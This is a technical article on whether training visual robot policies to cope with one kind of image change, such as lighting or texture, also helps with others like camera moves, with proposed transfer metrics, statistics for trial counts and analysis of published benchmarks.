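# Whether robustness to one kind of visual change carries over to others in learned visual policies

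## Visual policies, kinds of visual change, and what transfer means

A visual policy is a learned function that turns images into actions. For a robot arm, the images show a worktop and the actions are small gripper movements; for a game-playing program, the images are game frames and the actions are controller inputs. These policies usually do well in the setting they were trained in and worse when the picture changes, for example because somebody has put a cloth on the table, switched off a lamp or knocked the camera a few centimetres sideways. Engineers can prepare a policy for any one of these changes by training it on examples. It is much less clear whether that training helps with a change the examples didn't include, such as whether a robot trained on a hundred tablecloths does any better when the camera moves.

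### From image to action

*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a fairly typical robot policy. At each step, the network takes in the last six camera images and a written instruction such as "pick pepsi can". It outputs ten numbers, seven for the arm and gripper and three for the wheeled base.

The encoder is the part of the network that turns an image into internal features. In *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why it matters so much in a diffusion policy, which produces a short run of movements by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. Visual information reaches those movements only through the encoder, so if dimming a lamp changes the features, the movements can change too, even though nothing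 on the table has moved.

There are two common ways to train such a network. In imitation learning, a person repeatedly steers the robot through the task, and training adjusts the network until its output for each image matches what the person did at that moment. Yang and colleagues used 40 demonstrations per task on their real arm, while the dataset Xie and colleagues used for their robot contains over 115,000 across 13 skills.

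Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to increase the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, 2024) describes the usual setup for images, in which a critic network estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring and an actor network chooses the action the critic rates highest. Both networks use the same encoder, which is trained only on the critic's errors.

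### Adding variety during training

Either kind of training can include more visual variety than the original scene offers. Augmentation alters the training images, typically by shifting them a few pixels, passing them through a random filter that scrambles their colours and textures (random convolution), or blending them with unrelated photographs (overlay). Domain randomisation instead varies the settings of a simulator, such as its textures, lights and cameras. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) distinguishes the two by whether they act before the simulator draws the image (domain randomisation) or afterwards (augmentation). A simple filter can therefore be applied to any recorded photograph, but it cannot move a lamp and change the shadows to match.

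The logic of domain randomisation fits in one line, which *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) sets out. Suppose an image o(x, e) depends on something relevant, x, such as where the object lies, and on something irrelevant, e, such as its texture. Let y be the right answer and f the network. Training then minimises

average over x and e of loss( f(o(x, e)), y ).

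If y does not depend on e, this pushes the network towards answers that do not depend on e either. But the average covers only the values of e that the simulator draws. The formula does not constrain how the network responds to changes in other irrelevant properties that stayed fixed throughout training.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They hoped that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might look to the model like "just another variation". They tested the method on an object detector rather than a complete policy. The network took one image and returned the coordinates of a target on a table, and separate motion-planning software carried out the grasp. Each training image had new random textures on all surfaces, a new set of lights, up to ten distractors (objects irrelevant to the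 task), image noise and a slightly different camera position. The textures were unrealistic flat colours, gradients and checker patterns.

The detectors were off by about 1.5 cm on average on real photographs, and a robot using them picked up the target in 38 of 40 trials, many in heavy clutter.

Tobin and colleagues then left out one ingredient of the training at a time. Without distractors in training, the error on photographs with distractors rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, while the error on photographs of the object alone rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm. Random textures, lights and cameras were still part of that detector's training but did not make up for the missing distractors, so "enough variety" has to mean enough of the right kinds. Leaving out the camera randomisation had a smaller effect, raising the error on photographs of the object alone from 1.3 to 2.0 cm. But one fixed camera took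 all the test photographs, so this figure doesn't measure how well the detector would handle a moved camera.

### Sorting the changes

We can classify the changes a policy may meet by how they affect the image and by whether they require different actions. Almuzairee and colleagues distinguish photometric changes, which alter colour and light but keep the spatial arrangement of the picture, from geometric changes, which alter the arrangement. Photometric changes can more plainly be called appearance changes. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) calls a change visual if the images differ and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A change can be both visual and behavioural.

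| Change | What differs in the image | Does the right action change? |
|---|---|---|
| Texture or colour | Pixel values | No, unless colour identifies the target |
| Background | Pixel values | No |
| Distractors | Pixel values in the patches they cover; they may hide the target | No, unless they are in the way |
| Lighting | Pixel values, and also the places of shadows and highlights | No |
| Sensor noise | Pixel values | No |
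| Camera pose | The places of everything in view | No |
| Object pose | The place of the object | Yes |

The exceptions in the right-hand column do occur. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the robot must move a red beanbag and leave a blue one alone, so a policy completely insensitive to colour would fail. Gao and colleagues likewise classify distractors that don't change the required motion as visual changes, and clutter that does change it as both a visual and a behavioural change.

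"Pose", meaning position and orientation, covers two different problems, because either the object or the camera can move. Suppose a mug appears thirty pixels further left in the image than before. If someone moved the mug, the arm must reach further left. If someone turned the camera, the mug hasn't moved and the arm should do exactly what it did before. The mug's own pixels may look much the same in both cases, so the policy has to distinguish them by whether the table edge and the robot's arm have also shifted in the image.

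A moved object calls for equivariance, which means that a change in the input produces a matching change in the output, or f(g·x) = g′·f(x), where g is the change in the input and g′ is the matching change in the action. A moved camera calls for invariance, which means that the action stays the same, or f(g·x) = f(x). This assumes that the policy expresses its actions relative to the robot. If it expressed them relative to the camera, the numbers would have to change. A policy trained with only one fixed camera can succeed with the rule "further left in the image, reach further left". This rule works when the object moves but fails when the camera turns, because the object's position in the image changes while the correct action stays the same.

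Changing the camera pose, like changing a texture, leaves the right action the same, but it also alters the geometry of the image, as changing an object's pose does. Gao and colleagues tested several vision-language-action models, which are large pre-trained policies that take images and a written instruction. These models generally handled purely visual changes better than changes that called for new behaviour, except when the viewpoint changed. This suggests that the geometry of a change matters even when the right action stays the same.

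Lighting does not fit neatly under either heading. Dimming a lamp evenly mainly lowers pixel values, while changing its direction moves the shading and highlights, even if the average brightness hardly changes. Yang and colleagues point out that a cast shadow removes light that no pixel-by-pixel correction can restore. They put RetinexNet, a network for brightening dark pictures, in front of a standard policy. This raised the success rate from 44% to 74% when they darkened the images evenly, but only from 41% to 45% when they varied the intensity, direction, colour and shadow of the simulated lighting. The standard policy did about equally badly in both tests, so a difference in severity is unlikely to explain why RetinexNet helped much more in the first.

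Real lamps cause the same problem, and can make a policy reach for the wrong place even when no object has moved. In *RoboLight* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a robot stacked three coloured cubes inside a curtained enclosure with eight programmable lights. When the lights on the right-hand side were halved, the policy's error in locating the red cube grew from about 12 mm to 27 mm, and in most failures the gripper closed on nothing. Halving all the lights evenly raised the error nearly as much, to 25 mm, so moving shadows can't fully explain it. These numbers are rough because each condition had only 20 trials.

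### Difficulty, direct training and transfer

People who say that a policy is "robust to lighting" or that "randomisation helps" may be answering any of three questions, which can have different answers.

How hard a visual change is depends as much on the policy and its training data as on the change itself. Xie and colleagues' robot succeeded 92% of the time in the familiar setting, 89% against new backgrounds and 46% with the camera turned. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, found that recent general-purpose policies succeeded 90 to 100% of the time across changes in shadow and colour temperature and a 500-fold range of brightness, though they still depended on the wrist camera staying close to its usual position. Other policies from the same year fail almost completely in dim light.

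Another question is whether training on a change helps against that same change. In the simulated experiments of *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025), the change a policy handled worst was not reliably the one where more data helped most. The paper compared collecting demonstrations of the worst-handled change with a method that estimates how fast success grows as demonstrations of each kind are added, then collects those with the largest predicted gain. With 20 extra demonstrations, targeting the worst-handled change gave an average success of 51%, against 55% for the predicted-gain method. With 100 extra, the figures were 59% and 67%, though targeting the worst-handled change did better on one of the five tasks.

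Transfer means that training on one kind of visual change helps against a different kind. The natural measure is success on change B after training that included change A, minus success on B after otherwise equal training without A. A high score on B alone does not show transfer, since B may have been easy even without training on A. Training that varies everything at once cannot isolate transfer either. In simulation, Xie and colleagues cut the loss of success under new conditions from as much as 40 percentage points to under 10 by going from 5 training environments to 100. But each environment had its own textures, lighting, distractors and camera position, so we cannot tell from this result which kind of variety protected against which change.

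Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models*. They trained two copies of a robot policy on the same demonstrations, but for one copy they covered parts of many training images with cut-out objects and random patterns. They then tested both copies with uncovered images on a real two-armed robot, running 150 trials per policy in each condition.

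| Test condition | Ordinary training | Training with covered images |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80.7% | 86.0% |
| Blue tabletop | 0.7% | 78.0% |
| Brown tabletop | 1.3% | 65.3% |
| Low light | 10.0% | 72.7% |
| Distractors | 49.3% | 56.0% |

Neither copy had trained on new tabletops or dim light, and the gains there are very large. The gain under distractors is 6.7 points, but the same training improved success by 5.3 points with nothing changed, so very little of the gain looks like added robustness. One might have guessed the reverse, because cut-out objects pasted over a picture look far more like stray objects on a table than like a new tabletop or a dim room. Resemblance to the human eye is evidently a poor guide to what will transfer, and a better guide has to start from what each change does to the image and to the features. Ding and colleagues trained each version only once, and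 none of the four changes they tested on the real robot was a moved camera.

### Why transfer matters

Transfer matters because training a policy on every visual change is impractical. Zha and colleagues call exhaustive coverage "a prohibitively expensive undertaking". Seven kinds of change with ten settings each make ten million combinations. Even lighting alone can require a lot of data. Jin and colleagues recorded 2,800 episodes to cover 14 lighting conditions over three tasks, and they note that the combinations of colour, intensity and direction multiply with each added lamp. A simulator makes variety easier to produce, but its designers still have to think of each change before they can randomise it.

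Tests are limited in the same way. Almuzairee and colleagues found that earlier reinforcement learning methods largely failed when images were rotated or shifted. They argue that this weakness went unnoticed because existing benchmarks mostly tested changes of colour and background. Anyone who took those scores as a measure of general visual robustness was assuming, without a test, that robustness to colour and background changes would carry over to rotations and shifts.

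## How to test whether robustness carries over

To test that assumption, the experimenter trains several policies in the same way, except that each is trained on a different kind of visual change. The experimenter then tests every policy on every kind of change and compares the results with those of a policy trained without any changes.

### The train-by-test table

The first step is to choose families of changes, which are groups of one kind, such as all lighting changes or all camera moves. In *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025) propose five families for robot arms: object placement, number of objects, textures, lighting and camera pose. Gao and colleagues instead group lighting with blur and contrast, because simple image operations can imitate all three. That grouping suits uniform dimming but not moving shadows, so moved lamps are better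 treated as a separate family.

The experimenter then trains one policy per family, plus a baseline that sees none of the changes. All the policies use the same network architecture, number of demonstrations and amount of training. A simulator can redraw the same recorded demonstrations with new textures or from new camera positions, so the policies learn from identical movements and only the images differ. This doesn't work for object pose, because a new pose requires new movements.

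The experimenter then tests every policy on every family of visual changes and on the unchanged scene. The results go in a table with one row per policy and one column per test. The success rates below are invented, and the table includes only two families to keep it small.

| Training | Nothing changed | New textures | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes (baseline) | 85% | 50% | 40% |
| Varied textures | 85% | 75% | 50% |
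| Varied cameras | 85% | 55% | 80% |

Testing five families of visual change would require six policies and a table with 36 cells. Some reinforcement learning benchmarks, such as RL-ViGen and DMC-GB2, already group their tests by kind of change and could supply the columns. Tests that combine several changes can go in extra columns, but they can't replace the single-change tests, because any of the changes could have caused a failure.

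### Transfer score and recovered share

Write S(A, B) for the success rate on family B after training on family A, and S(0, B) for the baseline's success rate on B. The transfer score from A to B is

T(A→B) = S(A, B) − S(0, B),

and the recovered share divides that by the gain from training on B itself:

R(A→B) = T(A→B) / T(B→B).

In the invented table, the baseline succeeds 40% of the time with a moved camera. Texture training raises this to 50%, so the transfer score is 10 points. Camera training raises it to 80%, a gain of 40 points, so texture training recovers a quarter of the gain from direct training. In the other direction, camera training adds 5 points on new textures and texture training adds 25, so camera training recovers a fifth. The two fractions are separate measurements and need not agree.

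The transfer score shows whether texture training helps at all when the camera moves. The recovered share is more useful to someone hoping to skip collecting camera data, who in this example would miss three-quarters of the available gain.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used a forerunner of the recovered share for image classifiers. They divided a classifier's accuracy on a distortion, summed over six strengths, by the best accuracy that training on that distortion could achieve, without subtracting a baseline. By their method, the texture-trained policy would score 50/80, or about 63%, on the moved camera, but the baseline would score 40/80, or 50%, so most of the 63% would not come from transfer.

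Both of the newer scores can be negative. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers against each of five types of distortion and tested them against all five. Training against strong elastic warping lowered accuracy against all the other types.

The recovered share becomes unstable when direct training can add little. In *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a real robot succeeded in 49 of 50 trials under ordinary room light and in 46 of 50 with the light dimmed to about a tenth. Even perfect training on dim light could add only four successes, so one lucky trial would shift the recovered share by a quarter.

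### Keeping the comparison fair

Differences in the amount of training data between policies are easy to overlook. *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), for example, compares a policy trained on 200 episodes with colour jitter (random changes to the image colours) to one trained on the same 200 episodes plus generated episodes with new lighting. If the second policy does better in unfamiliar light, the reason could be the new lighting or the larger training set. A baseline trained with the same number of extra episodes in the original light would distinguish between these explanations.

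Tests also need to match the severity of the changes, because robustness can appear to transfer when a change is mild but not when it is harsh. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier against one type of pixel change and found that it seemed to resist slight elastic warping but not strong warping. They recommend testing a range of strengths for each type of change. The weakest should barely reduce the accuracy of a model trained on that type, and the strongest should either greatly reduce even that model's accuracy or confuse a person.

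Robot tests vary widely in how large their visual changes are. In *Evo-DexBench* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, light intensity varies by at most 30% and the main camera swings by at most 7.5° to either side. In *RoboLab*, light intensity varies 500-fold. Camera movement and dimming have no natural common unit, so a practical way to compare them is by how much each reduces the baseline's success.

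A results table should show each policy's success rate with nothing changed beside its rate under each visual change. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained TacitTouch, a policy that has no touch sensors but learns to imitate a teacher policy that has them. On four simulated tasks with nothing changed, TacitTouch succeeded 77.5% of the time, against 61.5% for an ordinary vision-only policy. With the cameras turned, the rates were 58.5% and 50.0%. The turned-camera results alone would suggest that TacitTouch is more robust to camera moves, but turning the cameras lowered its success rate by 19 points, compared with 11.5 for the ordinary policy. TacitTouch still did better with turned cameras because it is a better policy overall.

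Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSNAP*, found a different pattern when they mixed simulated demonstrations into real ones. Averaged over ten tasks on real robots, success rose by 9 points in clean conditions (from 32.7% to 41.7%), 11 points under changed lighting, and 18 points with a moved camera (from 13.3% to 31.7%). Subtracting the clean gain, as before, leaves little of the lighting gain but about half of the camera gain, and that half looks like added robustness. These results are not transfer scores, because the experiment did not isolate one family of training changes.

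Testing a policy on new settings within a trained family is different from testing it on a new family. *RoboAug* (2026) tests a policy on 170 background textures it had never seen. This is a demanding test of robustness to new backgrounds, but a test on backgrounds alone can't show how the policy would do with a moved camera. In the train-by-test table, the diagonal cells, where the training and test families match, should use unseen settings of that family. If they reused the training settings, memorised scenes could inflate the gain from direct training, which would make every recovered share in that column too small.

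On a real robot, the room can change between the tests for one row of the table and those for the next. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) reports a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then failed all eight trials from the same starting positions after somebody reorganised the lab. If the baseline had been tested before the reorganisation and a texture-trained policy after it, the transfer score would have been meaningless.

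They advise running all the policies in one session, from matched starting positions, and switching between policies without telling the evaluator which one is running. They also want a written definition of success. When three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over on the table, two counted it as a failure and one as a success.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend recording which stages of a task a policy completes. One of their policies finished a pancake task in 4 of 23 trials but flipped the pancake in all 23. When every policy scores near zero on a hard family, the earlier stages may still show some transfer.

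### How many trials it takes

Suppose a policy succeeds in 11 of 24 trials, or 46%. Its true success rate could be quite different. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for sets of ten trials. Its two ends are

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 11 successes in 24 trials, the interval runs from about 28% to 65%. Five successes in ten trials give 24% to 76%, and even ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of 72%.

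Comparing two policies takes more trials than most people expect. A standard approximation for the number each policy needs is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. Telling 50% from 60% takes 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or roughly 385 trials per policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a similar figure of about 356 for telling 60% from 70%.

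In the invented example, detecting the gain from direct training, from 40% to 80%, takes about 20 trials per policy, while detecting the transfer gain, from 40% to 50%, takes about 385. An experiment large enough to show that camera training works can therefore be far too small to show whether texture training helps with cameras. With 100 trials per policy, the 95% interval for the transfer score would run from about −4 to 24 points, and the recovered share could be anything from slightly below zero to nearly 60%.

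In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) tested Octo, a pre-trained policy, on putting a carrot on a plate with a real robot. When they raised the chance of distractors from 20% to 40%, its success rate fell from 68% to 59%, with 100 trials per condition. They could not tell from any of their statistical tests whether the drop was real. They estimate that, if those were the true rates, confirming the drop would take about 500 trials per condition.

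Adding trials until the difference becomes significant raises the risk of a false alarm, because each look at the data is another chance for one. Snyder and colleagues propose a sequential test, which fixes its stopping rules in advance and accounts for the repeated looks. For two towel-folding policies that succeeded 56% and 92% of the time, it reached a decision after 19 trials of each. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this kind of test to graded scores. Sequential tests save the most trials when the difference is large, so they help less with small transfer scores.

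A full table for five families has 20 transfer scores outside the diagonal. If each is tested at a 5% threshold, about one would look significant even if nothing transferred. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.25% here.

All these formulas assume independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, runs jobs one after another without resetting the scene, so an early mistake can spoil later jobs. According to the paper, counting each job as a separate observation would understate the uncertainty, so the analysis should treat each run as one observation or account for the dependence between jobs.

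A thousand trials of one trained network measure its performance very precisely, but a second network trained on the same data might perform better or worse. Studies that compare kinds of training data therefore need to train several networks on each kind.

### COLOSSEUM and rankings of difficulty

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is a simulated benchmark with 20 tasks, such as opening a drawer or stacking cups, and 14 kinds of change. Six of these alter the colour, texture or size of the object the robot handles or of the object that receives it. Another six alter the light colour, table colour, table texture, background texture, distractors and camera pose. The last two alter friction and mass, which are not visible in the camera image. The benchmark uses 213 textures, 20 colours and 78 distractor objects. Its camera moves are small, about 10 cm and 3° in the simulator's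 usual units. Object pose varies in every episode, including those with none of the 14 changes, so the benchmark does not list it as a separate change.

Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations per task, recorded without any changes, and then ran 25 test episodes for each combination of task and change. Single changes lowered success by 30 to 50%, and all the changes together lowered it by at least 75%. The hardest changes depended on the policy. Moving the camera hurt policies that worked from flat images, but had little effect on two that first combined depth images into a three-dimensional scene. Those two had more trouble with colours and distractors.

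Every policy in COLOSSEUM was trained without the changes, so the results fill only the baseline row of the train-by-test table. They can show that distractors are harder than a change of object size for a particular policy, but not whether training with distractors would improve robustness to other changes. *Learning to See and Act* (2025) has the same limitation because it reuses COLOSSEUM's procedure for six kinds of change. Even if policies that do well on one change also do well on another, this doesn't show that robustness carries over, because they may simply be better policies overall.

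COLOSSEUM's leaderboard ranks methods by the percentage change from their success rate without perturbations, which can also be misleading. A policy that falls from 40% to 36% would rank above one that falls from 90% to 72%, although the second succeeds twice as often under the change.

Pumacay and colleagues trained one policy, PerAct, directly on all the changes at once. Its success under those changes rose from 6.4% to 27.5%, still short of the 34.5% it had reached in unchanged scenes. They suggest that the changes make the tasks harder. If so, training may be unable to recover some of the loss, which is a good reason to divide the recovered success by the gain from direct training rather than by the whole loss.

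They also checked the simulator against a real robot. They rebuilt four tasks with 3D-printed objects, trained one copy of PerAct on simulated demonstrations and another on real ones, and compared the success rates. On average, a straight-line fit from one set of success rates accounted for 61.4% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.614). R² was between 0.74 and 0.94 for distractors, light colour, background texture and several other changes, but only 0.46 to 0.52 for camera pose, table texture and the colour of the handled object.

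This is decent evidence that the simulator can identify hard conditions, but much weaker evidence for trusting simulated transfer scores. The data points for each change come from different tasks, so a good fit may mostly mean that tasks hard in simulation are also hard in reality.

A smaller check compared three combinations of COLOSSEUM's changes with three natural scenes, such as a cluttered workbench, using five sets of ten episodes for each. Pumacay and colleagues report a strong correlation for two of the three, with R² values of 0.75 and 0.83. But R² doesn't show the direction of a relationship, and the success rates they list give a negative correlation in both cases. The five sets were repeats of the same condition, so there was little reason to expect them to correlate. The average success rates are more informative. They were 24%, 36% and 64% with the benchmark's changes and 12%,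 20% and 46% in the matching natural scenes, so the benchmark ranked the three correctly but overestimated success each time.

Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.887 between real and simulated success over ten tasks in scenes they reconstructed from single photographs. But on one task, the policy succeeded 50% of the time in reality and 73% in simulation. An error that large would obscure a 10-point transfer score unless it affected both policies equally. Repeating a few cells of the table on a real robot and comparing the real and simulated transfer scores would be a more direct check.

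### Labels that hide different changes

In TacitTouch's "Light" test, Yang, Wang and colleagues halve the pixel values of every camera image before the policy receives it, but don't change the lighting of the scene. Shadows and highlights stay where they were, and doubling the values would restore nearly the whole image. In simulation, neither TacitTouch nor the ordinary vision-only policy succeeded less often on average, but this doesn't show that either could cope with a lamp on the other side of the table. On a real robot, the same change lowered the ordinary policy's success rate from 50% to 39% and TacitTouch's from 72.5% to 66%.

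Other tests use the same label for quite different things.

| Test | What changes under "lighting" |
|---|---|
| TacitTouch | Pixel values only |
| *Evo-DexBench* | Brightness and colour of simulated lights, slightly, with the lights in fixed places |
| COLOSSEUM | Colour and brightness of three simulated directional lights |
| *RoboLab* | Colour temperature, exposure, and strong directional light with moving shadows |
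| *RoboAug* | 20 lighting settings, three of them with light that changes during the task |

Papers also use "camera change" for different tests. TacitTouch's test turns the main camera by up to 30° to either side, ten times as far as COLOSSEUM's. Which camera moves also matters. The policies in *RoboLab* tolerated a displaced external camera much better than a displaced wrist camera. Two papers can therefore reach different conclusions about whether some training helps with "lighting" or "camera changes" because they tested different changes.

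The term "generalisation" causes the most confusion. Some published results on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark come from policies that were fine-tuned on every family in the benchmark and then tested on the same families. A high score on such a test shows that direct training works, but it is no evidence of transfer, so it belongs on the diagonal of the table. For this reason, Kang and colleagues advise against training on their six test distortions, though they encourage training on others.

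A developer who wants to train on a broad mixture of visual changes can still measure transfer by leaving out one family at a time. To test the camera, for instance, the developer would train the policy on changes in textures, lighting and distractors, then compare its success with a moved camera to that of an equally large baseline. This cannot show which of the three helped, but it does measure how much the whole mixture protects against a change that nobody thought to include.

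## Predicting transfer from what each change does to the image

Testing every kind of training against every visual change takes several policies and thousands of trials, so it helps to predict which kinds of training might protect against which changes. For image classifiers, researchers have looked at which spatial frequencies a change affects and how much it alters the pixel values. Policies can also fail in another way, by recognising an object correctly but reaching for the wrong place.

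### A moved camera and a dimmed lamp

In the simplest model of a camera, the pinhole camera, a point X metres to the right of the camera's axis and Z metres in front of it appears

u = F · X / Z

pixels to the right of the image centre, where F is the focal length in pixels. As an illustration, take F = 500 and an object 1 m away. Each centimetre sideways then corresponds to 5 pixels, and a policy trained with the camera in one place can learn to convert pixels to centimetres at that rate.

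If the camera moves 5 cm to the left, the object appears 500 × 0.05 / 1 = 25 pixels further right. The policy still converts those 25 pixels into 5 cm, so it reaches 5 cm too far to the right.

Dimming the lights evenly does not change u, since brightness is not in the formula. The policy may still fail in dim light because its encoder no longer locates the object, and training on dimmed images can fix that. But this training only teaches the network to find an object at the same pixel in bright and dark images. When the camera moves, the network will find the object at the shifted pixel, and the policy will still miss by 5 cm.

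Appearance training could help with a moved camera in one limited way. A new viewpoint also brings in unfamiliar pixels, such as a different stretch of wall, which can confuse the encoder. If the camera moves only 1 cm, the resulting position error is 1 cm, which a wide gripper may tolerate. Any remaining failures are then recognition errors, and training on varied backgrounds might prevent some of them.

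If the gripper is in view, the policy could instead have learned a better rule, which is to steer by the gap between gripper and object in the image. With the gripper 80 cm from the camera and the object 1 m away, the camera move shifts them by about 31 and 25 pixels, so the gap changes by only about 6 pixels. This error vanishes as the gripper reaches the object's depth. Demonstrations from one fixed camera fit both rules equally well, and recolouring or dimming them doesn't favour either rule.

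Shifting a whole training image only roughly imitates moving the camera, because it moves every object by the same amount. In the example, an object 2 m away would shift by only 12.5 pixels, half as far as the one at 1 m. Turning the camera is easier to imitate, because a 3° turn moves everything near the image centre by about 26 pixels at any distance. But a 4-pixel shift corresponds to a turn of only about half a degree.

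### Two cues for the same quantity

The pinhole example explains why training may fail to help, but not why it might do harm. For that, suppose a robot must judge how high its gripper is above the table. It has two cues, the gap between the gripper and its shadow (cue 1) and the gripper's height in the image (cue 2). This too is an illustration. In training, each cue reveals the true height exactly, and the policy's estimate is a weighted average:

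estimate = w₁ · cue₁ + w₂ · cue₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

Any such weights fit the training data. Since the cues are equally good, ordinary training that starts with both weights at zero ends with both at 1/2.

If the lamps move at random during training, they add a random error with variance v to cue 1. The average squared error of the estimate is then w₁² · v, which is smallest when w₁ = 0, so training moves all the weight to cue 2.

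| Later change | Error after ordinary training | Error after training with moving lamps |
|---|---|---|
| A lamp moves and puts cue 1 off by 4 cm | 2 cm | 0 cm |
| The camera moves and puts cue 2 off by 4 cm | 2 cm | 4 cm |
| A change puts both cues off by 4 cm | 4 cm | 4 cm |

Training with moving lamps therefore makes the policy more robust to any other change that disrupts the shadow, but it doubles the harm from a camera move. It doesn't affect robustness to a change that disrupts both cues equally.

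Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* that real policies can rely on their cues very unevenly. Many robots have one camera overlooking the scene and another on the wrist, whose view barely changes when the scene camera moves. When the scene camera was moved, the success rate fell by 19 points for a policy with both cameras and by 67 points for a version with only the scene camera. In another test, a policy with both cameras still solved two-thirds of the tasks when its scene camera was black, but almost none when its wrist camera was. A policy that scores well with a moved scene camera may therefore be depending on the wrist view, which would make it very vulnerable if the wrist camera slipped.

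In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) works out a related effect for classifiers. The model adds up evidence from the object and from several "shortcuts", such as backgrounds that usually go with the right answer in training. Randomising a shortcut in every training image reduces its weight to exactly zero. Suppose the object contributes 2 units of evidence, shortcut A 1.5 and shortcut B 3. When only B is misleading, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the classifier is right. After training that randomises A, A contributes nothing, so the total is 2 − 3 = −1 and the classifier is wrong.

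Here the classifier no longer has A's contribution to the total, but the weight on B has not grown, unlike the weight on cue 2 in the gripper example. When both shortcuts mislead, the total improves from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that worst-case accuracy never falls as training covers more shortcuts.

Alavi then added eight artificial markings, such as borders and colour tints, to photographs of cats and dogs. Randomising four of the markings lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where the only misleading markings were among the other four. The effect was much smaller on composite photographs of birds, where randomising the background lowered accuracy by about 4 points when a watermark was misleading.

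The design of these experiments made harm more likely. The markings varied independently and each one predicted the answer, whereas a tablecloth unrelated to the right action gives a policy no evidence to lose. Including unaltered examples in training also reduces the harm. In a simulation of the simple evidence-adding model, without images, Alavi randomised shortcuts in only half of the training examples, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

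Training on one family of changes may also leave a network as sensitive to other families as before. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a network that learns to give matching features to two altered versions of an image keeps exactly the information that the alterations leave unchanged. A network trained this way on recoloured pairs should discard colour but keep the positions of objects, including any sign of where the camera is.

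### What should stay fixed and what should change

A network's output should either stay fixed when the image changes (invariance) or change with it (equivariance), depending on what the output numbers mean. Robot-frame actions give positions relative to the robot's base, and camera-frame actions give them relative to the camera. In each row below, the object appears 25 pixels further right in the pinhole camera's image than before.

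| What happened | Action frame | Correct change in the target position | Property needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object moved 5 cm right | Robot or camera | 5 cm right | Equivariance |
| Camera moved 5 cm left | Robot | None | Invariance |
| Camera moved 5 cm left | Camera | 5 cm right | Equivariance |

The old rule of 5 pixels per centimetre fails only for a moved camera with robot-frame actions. With camera-frame actions, practice with moved objects should therefore carry over to sideways camera moves. With robot-frame actions, the same practice strengthens the very rule that fails. (If the policy outputs small movements instead of target positions, a sideways camera move leaves the correct camera-frame numbers unchanged, and only turning the camera alters them.)

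*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) favours camera-frame actions for a similar reason. With robot-frame actions, the network has to encode the camera's position in its weights. Camera-frame actions must still be converted into arm movements using the camera's position, but this happens outside the network. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) instead gives the network the camera's geometry as an extra input.

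*Observer-Actor* (2025) compared the two approaches on a real robot. Camera-frame actions succeeded in 6 of 10 trials with a mug and 4 of 10 with a hammer. Robot-frame actions with the camera pose as an input succeeded in 1 of 10 with the mug and none with the hammer. Ten trials per condition is very few, but camera-frame actions did better on both tasks. The training viewpoints also had to vary enough that the policy couldn't ignore the images and rely on the camera pose alone.

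*Pix2Act* (2026) combines an equivariant network output with an invariant final action. Its policy marks target points in each camera's image, so the marks move when the image shifts or rotates. Triangulating the marks into one position in space then cancels out the camera's movement.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) show in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* that building the wrong property into a network puts a lower limit on its error. If the network must give the same answer for a whole set of inputs, its average squared error is at least the variance of the correct answers for those inputs. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in either of two places 10 cm apart. A policy that is invariant to the object's position can do no better than aim at the midpoint, which misses by 5 cm every time.

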